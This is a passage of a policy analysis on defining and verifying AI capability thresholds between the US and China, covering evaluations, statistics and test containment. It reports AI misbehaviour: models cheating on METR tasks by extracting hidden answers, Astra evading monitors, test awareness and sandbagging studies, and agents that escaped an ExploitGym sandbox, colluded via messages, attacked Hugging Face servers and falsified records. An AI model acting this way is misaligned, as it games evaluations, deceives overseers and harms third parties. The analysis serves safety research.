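Anthropic's older policy had one level for help to people with basic technical training and a higher one for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company has since moved to CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for new ones. The upper level used to depend mainly on who received the help, and now depends on what they could make. A model that greatly speeds up a state's production of a known agent might therefore have reached the old upper level but not CB-2.

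Thresholds for automated AI research are the hardest to apply across companies, because each company defines them by its own staff or pace of progress. Under Anthropic's older policy, the threshold was a model that could replace an entry-level remote researcher "at Anthropic". Google DeepMind's is a model that could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance four weeks instead of 20, and keeps this up for several months. A Chinese laboratory with different staff and fewer chips could run the same model and reach a different conclusion about whether it crosses the threshold, and an inspector would have to know how quickly the company used to make progress.

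*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, a rule that needs less measurement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Inspectors could check a date more easily than a rate of progress, but they would still need a definition of "help build", since engineers may use a model for anything from designing the next one to summarising their meetings.

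The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia scheme looks easier to match with the American ones. A yellow line is an early warning, beyond which a developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and a developer that crosses it should suspend development, deployment or both. These consequences are similar to those for OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels. But the Chinese scheme also considers where the model runs and who threatens to misuse it, so the same weights could move from one risk zone to another when a company changes its customers. In OpenAI's scheme, the capability level would stay the same, though the required safeguards might change.

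### What the companies promised at Seoul

The one attempt to get companies in several countries to set such lines together came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to state the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

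By December 2025, METR had counted 12 published policies, none from a Chinese company. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. So a year and a half after the summit, fewer than half of the 20 companies had set a capability threshold.

The nine thresholds also differ slightly from what the companies had promised. The companies had promised to say which risks were intolerable, but most of them described capabilities that call for more protection and left the remaining risk to be judged later. This was probably the honest choice, since nobody in 2024 could have reliably estimated the probability of a catastrophe. It was also convenient, because a company that has promised only "sufficient" safeguards can nearly always go ahead.

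Scientists have proposed blunter red lines. They did so at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Western and Chinese researchers. Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* summarises what top scientists from the two countries agree should be on such a list: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Under the Beijing statement, no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. On a literal reading, Astra probably crosses this line. Its release broke no agreement, because no government or company had signed the statement.

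These lines at least show that experts from both countries can write a shared list. They are short because, of the five parts of a threshold, they include only the task and sometimes the result. For instance, two governments could agree that a model must not "unduly" increase its power and still disagree about which models break that rule.

### A number, or a sentence that people must interpret

OpenAI's most recent proposal goes to the other extreme. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for tracking all frontier models with one number. Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is

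L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where n is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure means better prediction. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities appear in cybersecurity and mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, a model at 0.99 gives the right token a probability of about 37% on a typical guess, and one at 0.70 gives it about 50%.

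Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. His best argument is that a list of dangers includes only those somebody has thought of. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, doesn't know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit based on a general measure would stop developers without anyone having to guess which abilities will appear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks the measure is at least a better guide than training computation, because so much progress now comes from using computation more efficiently.

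L depends partly on how the developer splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 1,000. If the developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, L is 1.0. If it splits the same passage into 1,250 smaller tokens, L is 0.8, though the model predicts the passage no better. That difference is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but companies would still have to use the same text to compare results, and for now each uses its own. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's figures come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

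The limit would also be easy to get around. A developer could raise its model's measured perplexity by choosing test text that the model predicts poorly. Or it could stop at 0.71 and spend the rest of its money on teaching the model to reason. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so he would combine the figure with other measurements.

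On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, discussed shared limits but left open how anyone would enforce them. The company suggested that the test for passing the first limit should be how well people can monitor the models. Its latest evidence on this comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, which reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to.

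Other precise thresholds have become outdated or were too weak from the start. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can't measure any further improvement. xAI accepts a model for deployment if it lies in fewer than half the cases of a test that pressures it to lie. But when a threshold is broad, a side that suspects a breach has nothing specific to cite. The American government spent years accusing Moscow of breaking a limit set in kilotons, and "meaningful uplift" is far more open to dispute.

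The Chemical Weapons Convention's combination of a general definition and a list seems the better model. OpenAI already does something like it internally: it sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level, and then experts look further. An annex could read:

"A model crosses the cyber threshold if it can break into well-defended critical systems without a person guiding each step, or if it makes moderately skilled attackers at least twice as successful as they would be with the tools of 2021. A model that scores above any indicator in the schedule is presumed to have crossed the threshold, but scoring below all of them does not prove that it hasn't."

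The parties could replace a test that no longer works without reopening the definition, because the tests are listed in a separate schedule, and a developer would gain little by deliberately lowering one score. The parties would still argue about models that score below the threshold on every indicator but alarm the other side. If Washington thought a Chinese model met the definition and Beijing disagreed, the definition would make clear what they disagreed about, but they would need a new test that both trusted.

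## How is a dangerous capability measured?

Testers can't let someone try to start an epidemic to see whether a model helps, so they measure how well the model or its users perform on a safer task that resembles part of the danger. They then infer from the result how dangerous the model is. If the United States and China disagreed about a model's rating, they would have to settle every choice in this process, and most of those choices can change the rating.

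### One evaluation from start to finish

Before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic tested whether the model could help people make a known biological weapon. The test was based on the threat scenario behind Anthropic's CB-1 level, in which someone with about a science graduate's training makes and uses such a weapon. As a proxy, Anthropic asked biologists to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult but already published virus from synthetic DNA. Nobody carried out the protocols. Each participant had 16 hours over three days. Six had only the internet, as a baseline, ten had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview.

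To elicit as much capability as it could, Anthropic tested a version of Mythos without safeguards and gave it search and research tools. It also had the model write five protocols alone, in a harness with more tools. Graders scored each protocol against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would consider the result notable if people using Mythos averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. They did significantly better than the internet group, but their average of 4.3 was well above that threshold. Opus 4.6 users averaged 6.6, and Mythos alone averaged 4.0.

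Some of these choices are open to question. The participants had PhDs, though the scenario concerns people who don't. Beginners would probably write worse protocols, because they would follow bad advice that an expert would recognise, but they might also gain more from the model. The 1.8 is simply a tenth of 18. A protocol with one critical failure still doesn't work, but a competent reviewer could fix it much more easily than one with four.

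Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts rate the model's help with catastrophic weapons on a scale from 0 to 4. It regards a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. The median was 2, so the ratings met their threshold, although the protocol trial did not meet its own. Anthropic still applied its CB-1 safeguards. A treaty that lists several tests has to specify whether meeting one is enough. In the cyber annex drafted above, any single indicator creates a presumption, and a similar rule for biology would have created one for Mythos Preview.

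### Questions and tasks

The quickest tests are sets of exam questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't answer questions about growing viruses probably can't guide someone through growing them. A high score is harder to interpret, because experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

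In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal, and usually a program checks whether it succeeded. METR gives models software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a professional's day of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares it with what a new hire or an outside contractor could do, on tasks that are tidier than most jobs.

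In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| METR counts cheating attempts as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
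|---|---|---|
| Failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, and drops them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails four honestly and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if METR drops those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is longer than 16 hours only in the last case. Dropping attempts also leaves less data, particularly on long tasks, so METR's middle interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

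METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. The judgment may well be right, but the test METR had designed for the purpose contributed little to it.

The best scoring rule depends on the threat. A model that steals the answer key is of no use to a company that wants working software. In a cyber test, though, breaking into the files that hold the answer is close to the ability being tested. A treaty could require testers to report two scores, one counting stolen answers as successes and one counting them as failures, and its annex could specify which score applies to each threshold.

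### Ten runs at a simulated network

Most hacking exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack needs dozens of steps in the right order. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

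AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few to conclude that the newer checkpoint is twice as good.

The uncertainty in a result like 3 of 10 can be worked out exactly. A 95% interval contains every true success rate p for which

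P(3 or more successes in 10) ≥ 0.025 and P(3 or fewer successes in 10) ≥ 0.025.

That range is about 7% to 65%. For 6 of 10, the same method gives about 26% to 88%. The two ranges mostly overlap, and comparing the checkpoints directly is no more decisive. If both checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, one of the two sets of ten would have six or more about 37% of the time.

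AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. AISI is probably right about the improvement, but a treaty inspector with only the first comparison could not have proved it.

Showing that a model *can't* do something takes many more runs. If it fails all n attempts, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that its success rate is below p once

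(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Ten failures in a row rule out only rates above 26%. To get below 1%, the testers need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 runs without a single success. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run. At an invented price of $5 per million tokens, each run costs $500 and the full set about $150,000. A government could pay that, but it would learn about one network. A model that fails 299 times on The Last Ones might succeed at once on a network with a different weakness, and no number of extra runs on the first would reveal it. The testers would do better to spread the runs over many networks.

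A low success rate can still be alarming if an attacker can try again. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Even at 7%, the bottom of the range, it is about 30%. Repeated attempts are harder on real networks because a failed one may alert the defenders. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks, but that it could not be sure how the model would do against a well-defended one.

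### Trials with people

A simulated network tests a model acting alone, but measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory ran in the summer of 2025 and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in laboratories to carry genes.

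The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79,

with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The true effect could be a large reduction in success or more than a doubling.

In the Heron example, the treaty's threshold was either a doubled success rate or a gain of 20 percentage points. Hong's trial can't rule out a doubling, because the interval includes 2. But a rough calculation from the same counts puts the difference between 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better, which rules out a gain of 20 points. An official could correctly report that the models of 2025 were below the 20-point threshold and that it was unknown whether they had reached the doubling threshold.

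The trial was too small for the ratio because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

if the testers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, it gives about 320 in each group, four times as many as took part. A harder task would push the number up further, so an uplift threshold written as a ratio is most expensive to test exactly where hardly anyone succeeds unaided.

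Partial progress was more informative. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, though the range was 0.74 to 2.62 and they chose this analysis after the trial. The models probably helped somewhat, but the trial doesn't support the idea that they gave novices the skills of virologists.

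The models didn't help more partly because they gave wrong advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), in which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks. Some readers had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills nobody can learn from text. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) finished. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, which raises the completion rate to 41%. The researchers report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift, but they did not run one.

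Models already help novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices on eight sets of problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in the same month as Hong's trial, called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. It cites one study that found substantial help with proxies for acquiring a bioweapon, and earlier, smaller studies that found little or none.

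No published trial appears to have put novices in a laboratory with the models of 2026. The existing studies are desk work, like Anthropic's protocol trial, and some are very small. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared novices who used its Beam model to plan the reconstruction of a virus with novices who used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Everyone else in the group shared about 10 points, so the comparison depended largely on which group that one person landed in. Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

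### The software around the model

The clearest published evidence on how harnesses affect scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions that doesn't test dangerous capabilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a second one, at its best setting on each. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second uses features OpenAI designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compress long conversations.

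The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, far above its best result on the first. The high score also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was large either way, but a government could choose the pair of figures that exaggerated or played down a rival's progress.

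ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they have different uses. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. The higher score is the relevant one for a dangerous ability, since a criminal would use whatever software worked best. AISI faces the same choice with its series of short cyber tasks. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and accepts that this understates their abilities. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

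Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave models the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The models rarely chose well, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. A tester who stopped at the first result would call such a model incapable, while one who kept adding hints until it succeeded might end up measuring the tester's own expertise. Hints from a specialist also invalidate a test for a threshold about unaided novices, because those novices would not have a specialist's help.

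### What a shared protocol would have to fix

Two laboratories that want comparable results would need a written protocol to settle, before anyone sees a score:

- which version of the model they test. A later checkpoint can differ a good deal under the same name. Anthropic ran its trials with people on an earlier snapshot because they take so long, and used quick automated tests to check that the released model was similar. A treaty could allow that if it stated how large a difference would require a new trial;
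- whether safeguards are on. A test with them off measures what the model can do, and a test with them on measures the product. Both matter for a model that stays on its developer's servers. In the computer-based study of novices, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards;
- which tools and harness the model gets. Running both a common harness and the developer's own would avoid the mix-up over Astra;
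- how much time, computation and money each attempt may use. In Anthropic's protocol trials, people with Opus 4.6 averaged more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days to spread their 16 hours over instead of three, so the newer model may not have been worse;
- how many attempts count, and what happens to those that nobody finishes. Hong and colleagues counted people who dropped out as failures, and on that basis the models' benefit in growing cells just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, it was significant (P = 0.025);
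- what counts as success, how to score cheating, and who may change either. Hong's team lowered the mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended, though before anyone analysing the data knew which group was which. That was a defensible correction, but a rival government might not see it that way;
- what result leads to what decision. If the interval includes the threshold, as Hong's does for a doubling, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

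A model meets the cyber threshold drafted earlier if it takes over five of ten networks, given $10,000 of computation for each. This definition settles two or three of these points, but it doesn't specify the harness or the number of attempts per network, so two honest testers could still reach opposite verdicts on Heron.

### Tests that wear out

Even a well-written protocol will soon be out of date. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. The newer checkpoint succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in AISI's other series, which take experts eight hours or more. Testers call such a test saturated. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report leaves out the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached the ceiling of three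 public tests at once, including ARC-AGI-3, which was six months old.

New tests have so far been harder. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of writing attacks. On LabBench, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. LabBench has only 20 tasks, so the interval for Astra runs from 34% to 48%, and small changes at the top of the table don't mean much.

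Suppose a treaty's schedule presumes that any model scoring above 80% on a set of virology questions is dangerous. At first, only the most capable model scores that high. Two years later the test is saturated. Nearly every model scores above 80%, including ones no laboratory worries about, and developers ask the parties to remove the test from the schedule. They have a fair case, but if the parties agree before adopting a replacement, the treaty will have no biology test.

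Trials with people stay informative for longer, because helping a novice through weeks of laboratory work is much harder than answering questions. But they take far longer to run. A co-author of Hong's trial, writing for METR, counted four new frontier models launched while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for over a year. He thinks the main obstacle to more such trials is finding skilled staff, rather than the cost. He proposes large trials about twice a year, with quick tests on each new model in between. The large trials would show whether the quick tests are still predictive.

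His plan depends on being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company can do that if a trial finds a problem with a model that stays on its servers, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. The developer of an open-weight model would have to wait for the trial to finish before releasing it.

### From the proxy to the harm

Even with a sound protocol and a fresh test, the result measures only a proxy. In Hong's trial, the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so a person who completed every task would not have shown that they could set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or carry one project through from start to finish. That person also would not have made anything harmful. Anthropic cautions that even a perfect protocol for its virus would leave a significant gap, since the work is difficult for experts.

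These simplifications make a model look more dangerous than it is, but other features of the tests make it look less dangerous. In Hong's trial, four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for the models to examine. A real attacker might practise for longer, or use software that someone else had built around the model. AISI expected its models to get further with more than 100 million tokens. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and according to the METR post, trials of this kind might overstate or understate real effects.

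Testers can therefore give much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. One success under fair conditions establishes an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too soon. A model might also fail on purpose, which is a particular problem for rival governments. The difference becomes important as models approach a threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not reached CB-2, the level for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

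Negotiators could use each test to support a narrower claim. Ten runs support the claim that the newer Mythos checkpoint, given 100 million tokens and initial access to The Last Ones, takes over the whole undefended network in at least a quarter of its attempts, though they do not establish whether it is a danger to a country's hospitals. American and Chinese technicians could both check the narrower claim, even if their governments disagreed about how worried to be.

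## When would rival governments accept the same test result?

Suppose an American laboratory reports that Heron took over three of the ten test networks on its own, below the treaty's threshold of five. Officials in Beijing could doubt the report on four grounds. The laboratory may have tested a different model from the one Heron's makers use. The testers may lack skill, or may want Heron to pass. The makers may have seen the test beforehand and prepared for it. Or Heron may have detected the test and deliberately performed below its ability. Each doubt needs its own remedy, and nobody yet has a dependable one for deliberate underperformance.

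### Is it the same model?

A government can easily check whether two files are identical. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, and changing a single weight produces a completely different number. The testers could record the hash of the weights they tested, and an inspector could later compare it with the hash of the weights on the company's servers. A model that its makers adjust every week would fail this check after each adjustment, so a treaty would also have to specify which changes require a new test.

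The same weights can behave very differently depending on the harness and instructions they run with. After a serious accident in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into systems outside their assigned task. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the rate could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A reassuring test of the product may therefore be poor evidence of how the same weights behave in the company's own research.

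Beijing would want unreleased models tested too, because the most capable model may be one of them. In November METR published an 11-week study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up came from unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October.

### Had anyone seen the test?

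A leaked test can make a score too high or too low. If the exercises reach Heron's training data by accident, Heron may recall the answers and look more dangerous than it is. If Heron's makers obtain the exercises and want a low score, they could prepare Heron to do badly on them without reducing its general ability.

Testers can look for both problems by writing new exercises of the same difficulty. Suppose Heron solves 30 of the treaty's 100 exercises and 47 of 100 new ones. If the two sets are equally hard, a gap that large would arise by chance little more than one time in a hundred, and Beijing would have good reason to suspect that Heron had been prepared for the treaty's exercises. The treaty can publicly describe the kind of test it uses, but testers have to keep the exercises secret and keep replacing them.

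### Did the model know?

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

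Those models were answering a direct question, but models also mention the possibility of a test unprompted. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. That figure counts only what the model wrote down, so the model could have suspected a test much more often. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. By February 2026, this awareness was interfering with testing. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing group Apollo Research saw so many such remarks that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

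A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a safety measure look better than it is. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about whether it was in a test, and the researchers found that such reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, though the researchers couldn't establish how much.

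These findings apply mostly to tests of behaviour. A model that recognises a test of honesty can be honest during the test, but to distort a test of hacking ability it would have to fail on purpose. Apollo Research showed in late 2024 that a model can do this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of a set of multiplication problems right in normal conditions, but 34% after it read a document saying that models with high scores would lose their mathematical ability. The researchers had planted the document, so the result does not show how often a model would underperform deliberately unprompted.

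Rival governments also worry that a developer might train a model to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and asked another team to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably. The best detection method was to train the models further on the test's own tasks, and a single correct example was enough to bring out the hidden ability. But this training sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming on purpose, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

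A treaty could define what a model can do by its score after further training. Nobody would then have to prove concealment or accuse anyone of it. But the testers must be able to retrain the model, which requires either its weights or a lot of help from its makers.

### A test that attacked a bystander

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that could not solve a task began searching their environment for another way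 to pass.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

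The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. But they had inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check their records and reject flags obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, although as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built it. In about 7% of the transcripts, some agents falsified small parts of their own records.

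OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their explanation fits better, because the agents could already produce the flags. Still, the company and the investigators it invited looked at much the same events and attributed different motives to the agents, which is a bad sign for two rival governments investigating an accident together.

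The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI had missed several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the software store. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents had a new message board.

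### Rules for containing a test

A joint protocol would have to treat the test itself as a hazard, because testers who want to see a model's full ability must first remove the safeguards. For cyber tests, it could require that the testing party:

(a) isolate the model behind at least two independent barriers, and keep the scorer and the records where the model can't reach them;

(b) use only tasks that somebody has shown to be solvable;

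(c) keep someone on duty who has the authority to stop every run, and stop if the staff cannot explain an alarm within 30 minutes;

(d) tell the other party beforehand when the test will take place and from which networks, and report any escape at once.

OpenAI's figures support (b). The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Dropping every task that no model has solved would remove the tasks that would reveal a new ability. Such a task could stay in if a human expert had solved it.

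The time limit in (c) comes from OpenAI's new rules, which expect staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that claim after studying the attack in detail.

Notice of a test matters more between rivals than inside one company. If agents from a Chinese test turned up in an American hospital's network, the defenders would think China was attacking. Under (d) they could at least check whether the agents came from a network on the list. But notice could not excuse the intrusion, because a government might then announce a test as cover for a real attack.

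### Who would run the test?

Developers know their own models best, but they also have the most to gain from passing a test. A national institute is more independent of the developer but is still tied to its own country. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's measurements may be sound, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept its next results on trust.

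The two governments also have different powers over their own companies. Trump's June 2026 order offers Washington at most 30 days of voluntary access. That might be too short even with a willing company, since METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. China's Interim Measures let regulators inspect any provider of a public generative AI service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also assess their security and register their algorithms. But the technical standard for those assessments mostly covers forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and individuals' rights.

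So Beijing could probably order a Chinese chatbot company to take a treaty test, though its present rules exempt models that the public can't use. Washington could promise only the tests that American companies volunteered to take. In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for a law that would change this, with mandatory outside tests in four areas of risk and a government agency that could block a model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

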